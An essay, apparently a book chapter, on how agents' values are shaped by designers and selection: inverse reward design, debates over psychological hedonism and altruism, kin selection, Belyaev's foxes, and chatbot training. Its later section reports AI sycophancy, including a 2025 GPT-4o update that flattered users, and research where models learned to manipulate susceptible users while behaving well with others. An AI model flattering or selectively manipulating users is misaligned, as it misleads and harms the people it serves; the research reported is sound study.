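An agent could also be designed to doubt the reward function it receives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version of this inverse reward design. Singh and colleagues had assumed a limited agent and a designer who knows the fitness function, but in inverse reward design the designer is the one with limits. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments they have in mind, and the agent treats it as evidence of what they want.

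The agent assumes that a designer whose true reward is $w^*$ will write the reward $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{average true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ leads to in training}\big)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to a range of possible true ones. If two true rewards would have favoured the same behaviour in training, the written reward cannot tell them apart.

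For example, a designer tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass and forgets about lava. The written reward gives lava a value of 0, but any other value would work equally well on those maps. Suppose the robot treats lava values of 1, 0 and −10 as equally likely. It earns 10 for reaching its target and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the long route takes 8 steps and avoids it.

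| How the robot evaluates a route | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | 6 | 2 |
| Averages over the possible rewards | 3 | 2 |
| Assumes the worst possible reward | −4 | 2 |

Uncertainty about the true reward does not by itself keep this robot out of the lava, because the robot still takes the short route if it plans for the average of the rewards it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robots plan for the worst case.

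They tested the method on simulated maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, which was absent in training. In one test, two sensors agreed about every square during training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The method also reduced visits to lava when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known types. The robot then had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw readings, but the labels are not a weighted sum of those readings.

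The method assumes that the written reward led to good behaviour in training. If the racing boat could already circle for points on the training course, and the designer missed it, the agent would take the circling as evidence of what the designer wanted. The true reward must also be among the possibilities the agent considers, and in these experiments it considered only weighted sums of the features it could observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

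A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like. It would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases, which requires a designer who is available and can judge the answer.

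## Whether evolution would make pleasure the only goal

Pleasure looks like a better single goal than fitness, because an animal needs to know much less to pursue it. If evolution has made useful things pleasant, an animal that pursues pleasure will usually do what helps its genes spread. Psychological hedonists believe that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain.

A person wants something "ultimately" if the desire does not depend on a belief that getting it will satisfy another desire. Other desires are instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of a person who wants an espresso, believes that the best ones are at the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go there. The desire to go to the bar is instrumental. Hedonists agree that parents want healthy children, but think they want this only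 because they expect it to bring pleasure or prevent pain. One ultimate desire for anything other than pleasure or avoiding pain would refute hedonism, whether it was for another person's welfare, which philosophers call psychological altruism, for revenge, or for great works of art to survive.

Such a desire is hard to detect from behaviour. *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (Brunero, 2002) recounts experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which people who felt strong empathy for someone in trouble helped even when they could easily have walked away from the unpleasant sight. A hedonist can reply that they helped to avoid feeling guilty afterwards.

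Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and many say they would refuse it. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reply that even a hedonist might refuse, because the thought of plugging in may be so unpleasant. This reply works only if the hedonist cares far more about present feelings than future ones, since the dread would last a moment and the pleasure a lifetime. Sober and Wilson thought that neither experiments nor thought experiments had settled the question, so they asked which motives evolution was likely to produce.

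### Two ways to motivate a parent

Sober and Wilson concentrate on parental care, because human children need help for years and parents who neglect them are unlikely to have grandchildren. Selection could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. It could instead have given them an ultimate desire for pleasure alone, and made them feel good when their children do well and bad when they don't. A parent could also have both desires, which Sober and Wilson call pluralism.

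In an essay summarized in Wikisum's *Did evolution make us psychological egoists?*, Sober illustrates the difference between direct and indirect designs with fruit flies, which need to live in humid places. A fly could find such places directly, by sensing humidity, or indirectly, by sensing something that usually goes with humidity, such as darkness. Suppose a fly chooses between a humid spot and a dry one, and the humid spot is darker nine times out of ten. If both senses are right 95 per cent of the time, a fly that follows humidity chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one that follows darkness 86 per cent of the time. The indirect design would be better if the fly's sense of humidity were right only 80 per cent of the time, or perhaps if it used much more energy than its sense of darkness.

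Sober and Wilson compare the designs for a parent on three points:

- **Availability.** Selection can spread a design only if mutations have already produced it. A hedonistic parent already has beliefs about its children and desires that lead to action, so an ultimate desire for their welfare requires no new kind of mental part.
- **Energy.** The designs differ in what the parent wants, and wanting a child to eat should not burn more calories than wanting to eat.
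- **Reliability.** The hedonistic parent has to notice that the child needs help, as any parent does, but its own pleasure and pain must then lead it to act.

The comparison therefore depends on reliability. The fly that follows darkness might make up for the extra step with better information, but a hedonistic parent can't, because its distress depends on the same beliefs about the child that would lead an altruistic parent to help directly.

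Sober and Wilson describe several ways in which the extra step could fail. The parent might believe that its child is in trouble but not feel distress. If the parent notices trouble 95 per cent of the time and distress follows 95 per cent of the time, the parent will help in only about 90 per cent of cases. The child's doing well might also please the parent less than ice cream or a massage. A parent that found childcare less pleasant than it expected would learn to do less of it, unless it had an illusion that experience could not correct.

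Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are more reliable than one. If concern for the child and the pursuit of pleasure would each lead a parent to help 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, both will fail only 1 per cent of the time. Sober and Wilson therefore expect evolution to have produced at least some direct concern for children. They don't deny that parents also want pleasure.

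### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Stich finds most of these arguments weak. Selection could have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, but it gave them fear instead. It had to make the right beliefs cause fear, and make a tiger on the path cause much more of it than the prospect of a stubbed toe. If selection could do this for fear, it could do the same for parental distress. Stich credits Edouard Machery with the point that an altruistic parent has other ultimate desires, so selection would also have to make concern for the child strong enough to outweigh them.

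The comparison with fear shows that a feeling can reliably connect a belief to an action, but not that a desire for pleasure is involved, since a frightened animal may just want to get away from the tiger.

Stich points out that backups, such as a second motive, have drawbacks as well as advantages. People have only one heart and one liver, although a spare would sometimes save their lives. Sober and Wilson would need to show that the benefits of a second motive for parental care outweighed its drawbacks.

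Stich takes the argument about learning much more seriously. He distinguishes two kinds of hedonistic parent. One helps because it believes it will feel bad later if it does not. The other already feels bad because the child needs help, and believes helping will end the feeling. Either belief could change. A parent might decide that the distress would pass by itself, or that a drink would end it sooner, and would then have no reason to help. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare would have a reason to help whatever it believed about its own distress.

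But Stich replies that the parent's assumption about its feelings may not be an ordinary belief. Minds also contain what he calls sub-doxastic states, which guide thought and action much as beliefs do but hardly respond to evidence. The rules of grammar are an example. A speaker can have mistaken beliefs about the rules of their language and still speak it correctly, because those beliefs don't affect the rules the mind uses. According to the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, children are also born with assumptions about physical objects that still affect how they perform in experiments after they have learned better theories.

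A parent may want to help a child only to avoid the pain that the parent assumes neglecting the child would bring. If nothing the parent learns can remove that assumption, the desire to help is as stable as an ultimate desire. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open the possibility that parents are hedonists.

Garson (2016) answers in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* that Stich's parent still has one more part that can fail. For example, a mutation might prevent the fixed assumption from developing, and even a very small difference in reliability can matter over many generations. But a design with more parts isn't always less reliable. An ultimate desire for a child's welfare also has to develop properly, and nobody has measured how often either design would fail.

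Schulz (2011), in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, finds Sober and Wilson's case still compelling. He argues that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to support all of Stich's conclusions. Garson, who also draws on Schulz, treats the evolutionary argument as one piece of evidence to combine with findings from neuroscience and social psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Schulz argues in later work that selection can also favour altruism because it is efficient. A parent that wants its child's welfare directly might save the effort of working out how helping will make it feel. This would challenge the assumption that the designs need the same resources, because the altruistic one would need less.

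### Can evolution detect what experiments cannot?

Other critics accuse Sober and Wilson of inconsistency. Sober and Wilson claim that neither psychological evidence nor philosophical argument gives grounds for rejecting hedonism. Harman (2000), in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?*, argues that to establish this, they would need a general method for turning any account of human motives into a hedonistic one. But the same method would turn the altruistic parent in their evolutionary argument into a hedonist, and that argument would fail too.

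Brunero describes a parent that follows exactly the same rule as the altruist, to do whatever it believes will most improve its children's welfare, but has this desire only because the desire brings warm feelings and prevents guilt. Selection acts on what parents do, so it cannot favour one of two parents that always do the same thing. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two would behave differently, psychologists could in principle observe the difference. Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, similarly finds that the evolutionary argument and the experiments rely on the same everyday assumptions about how beliefs and desires lead to action, so it makes little sense to accept one and dismiss the other.

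Sober and Wilson have a partial answer to this objection. A parent that failed to help just one more time in a thousand than an altruist would look the same in any ordinary experiment, but could still leave fewer descendants over thousands of generations. This answer doesn't work if Brunero's parent behaves exactly as an altruist would, and it depends on knowing which design is slightly less reliable. Sesardic (1999), in *Altruism*, calls the evolutionary argument original but largely speculative, since so little is known about how brains produce beliefs and desires. He finds it odd that Sober and Wilson rely on it while doubting a programme of experiments that has already eliminated several egoistic explanations.

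The argument does succeed against one kind of hedonist, a parent that learns freely from experience and cares for its child only while it believes that caring is pleasant. Such a parent might give up whenever childcare was disappointing, so selection would have favoured a trait that prevented this. That trait could have been an ultimate desire for the child's welfare or a fixed assumption about feelings. An ultimate desire is the simpler solution, which is some reason to expect it but far from proof.

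*The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2022) adds that an ultimate desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive if it is reliably useful from one generation to the next, so that individuals do not have to learn it. Human infants have always needed care, so concern for them easily meets this condition. A desire to help a particular neighbour may not, because some neighbours return favours and others don't.

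### Wanting pleasure and learning from pleasure

Brunero's parent is a strange kind of hedonist, because it may have no beliefs about its own feelings. Brunero explains this by comparing two people who want their fathers to be healthy. Alice wants this because she believes it will make her mother happy. Barry's desire gives him a warm feeling, but he has no belief about this effect and does not act to get it. The warm feeling may help explain why Barry still has the desire, but the desire is for his father's health.

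Garson similarly distinguishes two types of hedonism. Inferential hedonism, or I-hedonism, is the traditional theory that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring pleasure. According to reinforcement hedonism, or R-hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, but each of these desires lasts only because it is in fact associated with pleasure or the avoidance of pain.

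The two theories make different predictions about when a parent would stop caring:

| What happens to the parent | I-hedonism | R-hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly comes to believe that helping its child will bring no pleasure and prevent no pain | The desire to help disappears | The desire remains while it is still associated with pleasure |
| Helping, and the thought of helping, stop being pleasant, but the parent does not notice | The desire remains | The desire fades |

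R-hedonism allows many ultimate desires because pleasure can strengthen each one separately. A monkey may enjoy figs, company and the sight of its young, and come to want all three for their own sakes. It doesn't need to believe that they have anything in common, or to trade one for another whenever that would bring more pleasure. Garson compares a person's desires to a population under selection, in which those associated with pleasure survive and the rest die out.

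Some desires last for decades without being satisfied. A monk may want sex all his life, and many people want world peace. Garson explains that imagining that a desire is satisfied can be pleasant enough to maintain the desire. People can also enjoy imagining revenge while expecting actual revenge to make them miserable.

Garson's main empirical support comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it ill some hours later. The rat still sought out sugar water, but when it tasted the sugar again, it felt sick immediately and soon lost interest. Dickinson proposes that the rat has one system for pursuing goals and another for conditioned responses. The second had already connected sugar with illness, but the rat's goals changed only when it felt the nausea. On this theory, the function of pleasure and pain is to keep an animal's goals in line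 with its body's needs.

The experiment shows how a feeling can change what an animal wants, but Garson concedes that an I-hedonist could also explain the result: the rat may have wanted pleasure all along and corrected a mistaken belief about sugar. Garson prefers R-hedonism mainly because he has other reasons to reject I-hedonism, chiefly Sober and Wilson's argument, so doubts about that argument also weaken his case.

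A person who strongly wanted something but expected no pleasure from it would be better evidence against I-hedonism. Some people with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of the drug L-DOPA even though they do not enjoy it much, and they may know this. But Garson finds no well-documented case of someone who expects no enjoyment at all from what they want.

R-hedonism could also be false. If dopamine signals caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, pleasure would be a side effect and would not maintain desires. The theory also says that pleasure is the *only* thing that maintains ultimate desires, which is much harder to support than the claim that it maintains some of them. A young monkey that came to want a leaf just because its mother wanted it, as in Rigoli's account of learned incentives, would be a counterexample if pleasure played no part. Sober and Wilson's argument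 does not help decide whether R-hedonism is true. They could treat altruism and I-hedonism as using the same amount of energy because the two differ only in what the parent wants. But R-hedonism and its rivals propose different mechanisms for strengthening desires, and nobody knows which uses less energy.

Some philosophers think concern for others is less than fully altruistic if a person learned it through reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism, because the person has the desire only as a result of having benefited from it, but they still count it as altruism. They seem right to do so, because the origin of a desire does not determine what it is a desire for. A mother who came to love her child partly because caring for the child was pleasant may still refuse a drug that would give her the same pleasure without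 the child.

### Why happiness wears off

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker model an animal that pursues its own happiness, and work out what it should evolve to be happy about. The animal's happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and the animal cannot distinguish between two options if their expected happiness is too similar. Without these limits, happiness could simply rise with success, but in the model its narrow range has to be used to separate the options the animal actually faces.

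In their model, the best arrangement makes the animal as happy as possible when it does better than a benchmark and as unhappy as possible when it does worse. The benchmark should be close to what the animal could expect to achieve, so it should change with the animal's past success and with how well others around it are doing.

For example, suppose a monkey gathers an average of $m$ kilos of fruit a day, depending on where it looks, and the daily amount varies around this average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kilo. The monkey's happiness is 1 on days when it gathers more than a benchmark $t$, and 0 on other days. Its expected happiness is then

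$$\Phi(m - t)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Suppose the monkey can notice a difference in expected happiness only if it is at least 0.04. If the best place to look yields 5 kilos and the benchmark is also 5, the monkey will notice when another place yields 0.1 kilos less. Now suppose the fruit becomes more plentiful and the best place yields 8 kilos. If the benchmark stays at 5, the monkey is happy almost every day, and another place would have to yield about 1.3 kilos less before it noticed. Raising the benchmark to 8 makes it as discriminating as before.

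As long as the benchmark adjusts to each season, the monkey's expected happiness is one half in both, even though it has 60 per cent more food in the better one. Rayo and Becker use this to explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours. Their result depends on the limits they assume, and real feelings have more than two levels. But if the explanation is roughly right, an animal's happiness indicates which of its present options is better, and is a poor measure of how well its life is going.

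### Expecting more pleasure than will come

A moving benchmark creates a problem for an animal that plans ahead, which Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson address in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (2011). Experienced utility is the pleasure or satisfaction a person gets from an outcome, and decision utility is the value that guides the choice. Psychologists report that decision utility is routinely too high, so people expect to enjoy the results of their choices more than they do. Robson and Samuelson argue that this difference may be useful.

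Suppose a monkey can spend the next two weeks in territory A or territory B, and more figs mean more descendants. Its pleasure each week is the number of figs it gets minus a benchmark. The benchmark is 9 this week, and by next week it will have adjusted to whatever the new territory provides.

| | Territory A | Territory B |
|---|---|---|
| Figs this week | 10 | 8 |
| Figs next week | 10 | 14 |
| Total figs | 20 | 22 |
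| Pleasure the monkey will feel | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Pleasure it expects if it ignores the change in benchmark | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

A monkey that correctly predicted its own feelings would choose territory A and get fewer figs. If it instead judged both weeks by today's benchmark, it would choose B, which is better for its fitness, and then enjoy the second week much less than it expected. Robson and Samuelson conclude that separating the two kinds of utility reduces the conflict between adjusting pleasure to experience and making good plans.

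This is a difficulty for the idea that pleasure could be an animal's only goal. If an animal wanted only pleasure, then the better it understood its feelings, the more willing it would be to give up lasting benefits that it would soon take for granted. Selection could prevent this by making the animal mispredict its feelings however often it was disappointed. Sober and Wilson thought a hedonistic parent would need this kind of uncorrectable illusion, and Stich's sub-doxastic states show how a mind could contain one. Alternatively, the monkey could want the figs themselves, and its choice would not depend on any prediction about pleasure.

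### Whether complex values came late

Another view is that human values were once few and became complex only when people had met their basic needs. Abraham Maslow proposed a similar idea in his 1943 hierarchy of needs, in which people mostly pursue safety, then love, then esteem, as they satisfy the earlier needs.

People's choices can give this impression even if their values never change. Suppose a person's first meal of the day is worth 10 to them, the second 5 and the third 1, while an hour of music is worth 3. If they have time for only two of these, they will eat twice. If they have more time, they will listen to music before eating again. Someone who observed them only when they had little time would conclude that they cared only about food.

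There is also direct evidence that some values beyond bodily needs are old. The hungry rats explored a new space before meeting their basic need for food, and parents must have cared for their children through many famines. The view is more plausible for values that people learn. If pleasure strengthens desires, as Garson thinks, people with time to try more things, such as playing the violin, will come to want more of them for their own sake.

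## Values selected for the benefit of others

Parents can lose food, sleep and sometimes their lives by caring for a child. Selection still favours this care if it helps the genes behind it to spread, whether or not the parent benefits. Other people and animals can also shape an agent's values. For example, a mother teaches her children to share, a trader deals only with people who seem honest, and a breeder keeps the calmest foxes. They all favour values that suit themselves, and those values may help or harm the agent that ends up with them.

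### What Hamilton's rule counts

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes an animal help its relatives will become more common. Biologists call the condition Hamilton's rule:

$$rB > C$$

Here $C$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $B$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins.

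Suppose a monkey with such a gene gives up one offspring so that her sister can raise three more. Her own offspring would have had a one in two chance of carrying the gene, and each of her sister's has a one in four chance of inheriting it from the same ancestor. On average, the gene loses half a copy and gains three quarters of a copy. If she did the same for a cousin, it would gain only three sixteenths of a copy, and selection would work against the gene.

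Richard Dawkins built *The Selfish Gene* (1976) around the gene's-eye view, on which selection favours whatever gets genes copied, and bodies are the vehicles that carry them for a generation. A worker honeybee raises her mother's offspring instead of her own, and usually dies if she stings a mammal. This behaviour does nothing for her own survival, but helps copies of her genes spread through the queen's young.

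A gene can spread while harming many of the animals that carry it. A male mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype can pass it to 90 per cent or more of his young, whereas an ordinary gene would reach half. Mice with two copies often die before birth, and the males that survive are usually sterile.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich applies the gene's-eye view to people in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). Most of what helps a person's genes spread, such as eating and staying alive, is also good for the person. But a gene that made young men take deadly risks to impress women could spread if enough of them had children before they died. Stanovich thinks deliberate reasoning lets people notice such conflicts and put their own interests first. He thinks people should keep the desires they still endorse after thinking about them, even if those desires spread because they helped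 genes. Most parents, for example, would keep their love for their children.

### A child who wants more than its parent will give

Robert Trivers used Hamilton's reasoning in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) to show that selection can give parents and children different preferences about the same act. Suppose extra milk would give a child 3 more future offspring and a future full sibling 4 fewer. The mother is equally related to both children, so she does better by saving the milk. The child is twice as related to itself as to the sibling, so it does better by drinking it.

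| Whose genes | Gain from the extra milk | Loss | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother's | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ½ × 4 = 2 | Refusing |
| The child's | 1 × 3 = 3 | ½ × 4 = 2 | Demanding it |
| The child's, if the sibling will have another father | 1 × 3 = 3 | ¼ × 4 = 1 | Demanding it |
| The future full sibling's | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Refusing |

Mother and child would both favour the milk if it cost the sibling less than 3, and neither would if it cost more than 6. Between 3 and 6, the child would favour it and the mother would not. With a half-sibling on the way, the disagreement would continue up to a cost of 12. Trivers used this to explain conflict over weaning. As a child grows, milk helps it less but delays the next birth just as much, so eventually the mother should stop nursing while the child should still object.

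Trivers also expected parents to teach their children to be more generous to relatives than is good for the children's own genes, and expected the children to resist. On this account, a child who learns to value sharing has acquired a value that benefits its parents and siblings. The child may still gain from it, since sharing also helps it make friends outside the family.

The theory predicts that parent and offspring will disagree, but not who will win. Some of the best evidence comes from pregnancy, where teaching plays no part. David Haig pointed out in *Genetic Conflicts in Human Pregnancy* (1993) that the placenta releases hormones that tend to keep sugar in the mother's blood for longer, and that the mother responds by producing more insulin. This looks wasteful unless selection on the fetus's genes favours a larger share for the fetus than selection on the mother's genes does.

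### Why it can pay to be honest

People also select values when they choose business partners. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that this could favour people who are honest even when they could cheat undetected.

Suppose two people can each earn 2 by working alone, or 4 by working together honestly. If one cheats, the cheat earns 6 and the honest partner earns nothing, and nobody can prove what happened. An honest person should then accept a partner only if the partner is more likely than not to be honest. Someone who obviously cares only about money will have to work alone and earn 2, while someone who is obviously honest will earn 4. The honest person earns more because they have a value that rules out cheating, even though cheating is the most profitable choice.

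A person would do even better by seeming honest and then cheating. Frank answers that feelings such as guilt and sympathy show in people's faces and voices and are hard to fake. For example, if an honest person persuades an honest partner 90 per cent of the time, they earn 3.8 on average, and a pretender earns more than that only by passing as honest more than 45 per cent of the time. Frank therefore expects a mixture of honest people and pretenders. When almost everyone is honest, checking a partner is hardly worth the trouble, so pretenders do well until people start checking again.

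The philosopher Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, discusses the economist Herbert Gintis's version of this argument. People need a good reputation to find partners, and the best way to get one is to deserve it. Moral emotions make both promises and threats credible. Someone who would angrily walk away from an unfair deal is likely to get a better offer. These emotions still leave room for calculation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. People often refuse low offers, but less often when a rival might accept.

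The economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Don Ross think that even selfish people would cooperate if they were prudent. In a small group, everyone sees how everyone else behaves, and a mild warning is often enough, such as Ross's example of a joke about a drinker who is slow to buy a round. Sterelny agrees that people in such groups can easily learn how others behave, but doubts that they can punish each other without much risk to themselves. Some people resent the joke, and quarrels can turn violent. The joke also works partly because the drinker cares what the others think, and a purely selfish person would care about that only if it affected how much beer he got.

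Sterelny concludes that a prudent egoist and a sincere cooperator might have behaved almost identically in the small foraging bands of the Pleistocene. Sincere emotions may have been the only way to get prudent behaviour out of apes with strong feelings and poor self-control. In larger societies, where people deal with strangers and rely on gossip, the two begin to act differently because there are more chances to cheat unseen. So Frank's argument for sincerity matters most where people can hide their actions but not their character. A sincere value that benefited its owner in a band of foragers may harm its owner in a city where nobody can tell who has it.

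### What the fox breeders got

Partners can refuse to deal with someone, but a breeder controls which animals reproduce. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first forty years of the experiment. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and the researchers gave each fox a final score at seven or eight months. In later years, only about 4 or 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females bred. The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any tameness would come from their genes.

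By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The researchers called these foxes the "domesticated elite". They made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent of the population by the time of Trut's article. Domesticated pups first showed fear of unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, rather than at six weeks. After 12 generations, the resting level of stress hormones in the foxes' blood was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 it had halved again.

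The foxes seem to want human company, not just tolerate it. When the researchers tested pups in groups, the pups snarled at each other as they competed for the handler's attention. Belyaev selected the foxes to test a theory about domestication, and they ended up liking people.

The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. From the eighth to tenth generations, some had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails. Belyaev proposed that the genes behind tameness also affect hormones that control how an animal develops, so selecting for behaviour changes the body as well. Trut notes that most of the new traits remained rare, appearing in from a few foxes in a hundred to a few in ten thousand.

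*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes this explanation. It traces the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s and selected them for unusual coats. White patches and floppy ears already existed in the Canadian foxes, so selection for tameness in Siberia did not create them.

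Selection for tameness might still have made these traits more common. White patches appeared in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. For ears that were slow to stand up, the difference was only 0.23 per cent against 0.17 per cent. Lord and colleagues reply that both populations descend from so few foxes that chance could explain even large differences. They also found no data showing that, among the selected foxes, the tamer ones are more likely to have these traits. This is the more serious gap, because tamer foxes should have the traits more often if tameness and the traits share a genetic cause.

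Other biologists think the criticism goes too far. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) cites Zeder's reply that signs of domestication in the founding foxes can't show that domestication has no typical signs. *Defining the domestication syndrome* (Wright and colleagues, 2020) defends a small core of traits that domestic animals share, but agrees there is little evidence of a common genetic cause. *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and Karlsson) answers that the only trait all these animals share is tameness, which they share by definition. Gleeson and Wilson suggest that captivity changes animals mainly by changing how they reproduce. For example, males no longer have to fight or display for mates.

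A newer experiment allows a better comparison because it uses red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of domestic chickens. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* (Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen, 2025) compares birds after 13 and 14 generations of selection for low or high fear of humans. Earlier work had found that the tame birds grew faster and had smaller brains. In the new study, tame chicks played more overall, played more with objects and play-fought less, and domestic chickens differ from junglefowl in the same ways. But the tame chicks also ran and flapped their wings more, whereas domestic chicks do this less than junglefowl. The results give Belyaev's idea some support, although the study compared only one tame line with one fearful line, so chance may explain part of the difference.

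All sides accept that selection changed how the foxes respond to people, but they disagree about how much else tends to change with tameness. A breeder who selects for one trait can't yet predict what else will change.

### When users do the selecting

A company that trains a chatbot has a role like Belyaev's. It decides which answers to reward, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. If the reward depends on users' ratings, users help decide too. Many people like to hear that they are right, so this can produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

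*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this in human comparisons of paired answers, used to train models. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views, with its other measured qualities held equal. The paper also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

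In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI's checks before release did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

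A small preference among users can have a large effect. Suppose a chatbot goes along with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and users approve of 70 per cent of those answers but only 60 per cent of the answers that correct them. If each round of training favours answers in proportion to their approval, the share $p$ that go along with the mistake changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(0.7-0.6)}{\text{average approval}}$$

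The share rises to about 23 per cent after one round, 54 per cent after ten and 85 per cent after twenty. The biologist George Price published the general form of this equation in 1970 to describe how selection changes any trait that correlates with fitness. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) derive a similar condition for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a model more sycophantic when the answers it already gives tend to earn more reward if they agree with the user. Such differences in reward were common in their experiments.

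Users who reward agreement don't necessarily benefit from it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In its experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Sycophancy may therefore be good for the company, at least until users notice the harm.

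Frank's mechanism gives users little protection, because they can't see a model's face or watch how it treats other people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the users who would reward manipulation and to behave well with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Someone who judged such a model by their own conversations would probably have trusted it.

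### Whether such values are bad for the agent

If a selector gets all the benefit of a value and suffers none of the harm, selection does not limit how much the value harms the agent. Chicken breeders have selected meat birds for fast growth, and the birds have acquired enormous appetites, which are profitable for farmers. Birds kept for breeding would grow too heavy to stay healthy and fertile if they ate as much as they wanted, so farmers restrict their food and they are hungry for much of their lives.

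But the interests of selector and agent can coincide. Frank's honest traders earn more because other people benefit from their honesty. A fox that is calm around people probably suffers less in a cage than a frightened one. Trut reports that Scandinavian fur breeders bought some of the tame foxes because animal-rights groups wanted animals that captivity would not distress.

Whether tameness is good for a fox therefore depends on the alternative. A tame fox is probably better off than a fearful one in the same cage, but a breeder who can make foxes calmer has less reason to give them a better life. Domestication also leaves many of an animal's desires unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, notes that junglefowl bred for low fear of humans were just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. Breeding can even add a desire that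 captivity frustrates. The Siberian foxes were eager for human company but spent most of their lives in cages with very little of it. For many years, the researchers paid most of the project's expenses by selling the pelts of the foxes they culled.

A value that evolved to benefit someone else isn't necessarily bad for the agent that holds it. Its origin is a reason to check, especially when the agent cannot leave and whoever selected for the value doesn't share the harm. Nobody knows whether anything can be good or bad for a language model, but sycophancy can harm users either way.

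The word "benefit" also means different things in these cases. A farmer, a child and a user can each be better or worse off depending on the money, milk or advice they get. A gene benefits only in the sense that it leaves more copies, and nothing suffers if it leaves fewer. In Stanovich's conflict between people and their genes, only the people have interests, so a couple who decide not to have children do not wrong their genes. In the conflict between a mother and her child, both can be harmed, although Trivers counts their descendants rather than measuring how well their lives go.

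### Whether the values are the agent's own

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a person who wants to be frozen for centuries and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots, so the designer gives it the ability to form its own plans. Dennett points out that people stand in much the same relation to their genes as the robot does to the sleeper. Anyone who says the robot's goals really belong to the sleeper, merely because of why the robot exists, would have to say that their own goals really belong to their genes.

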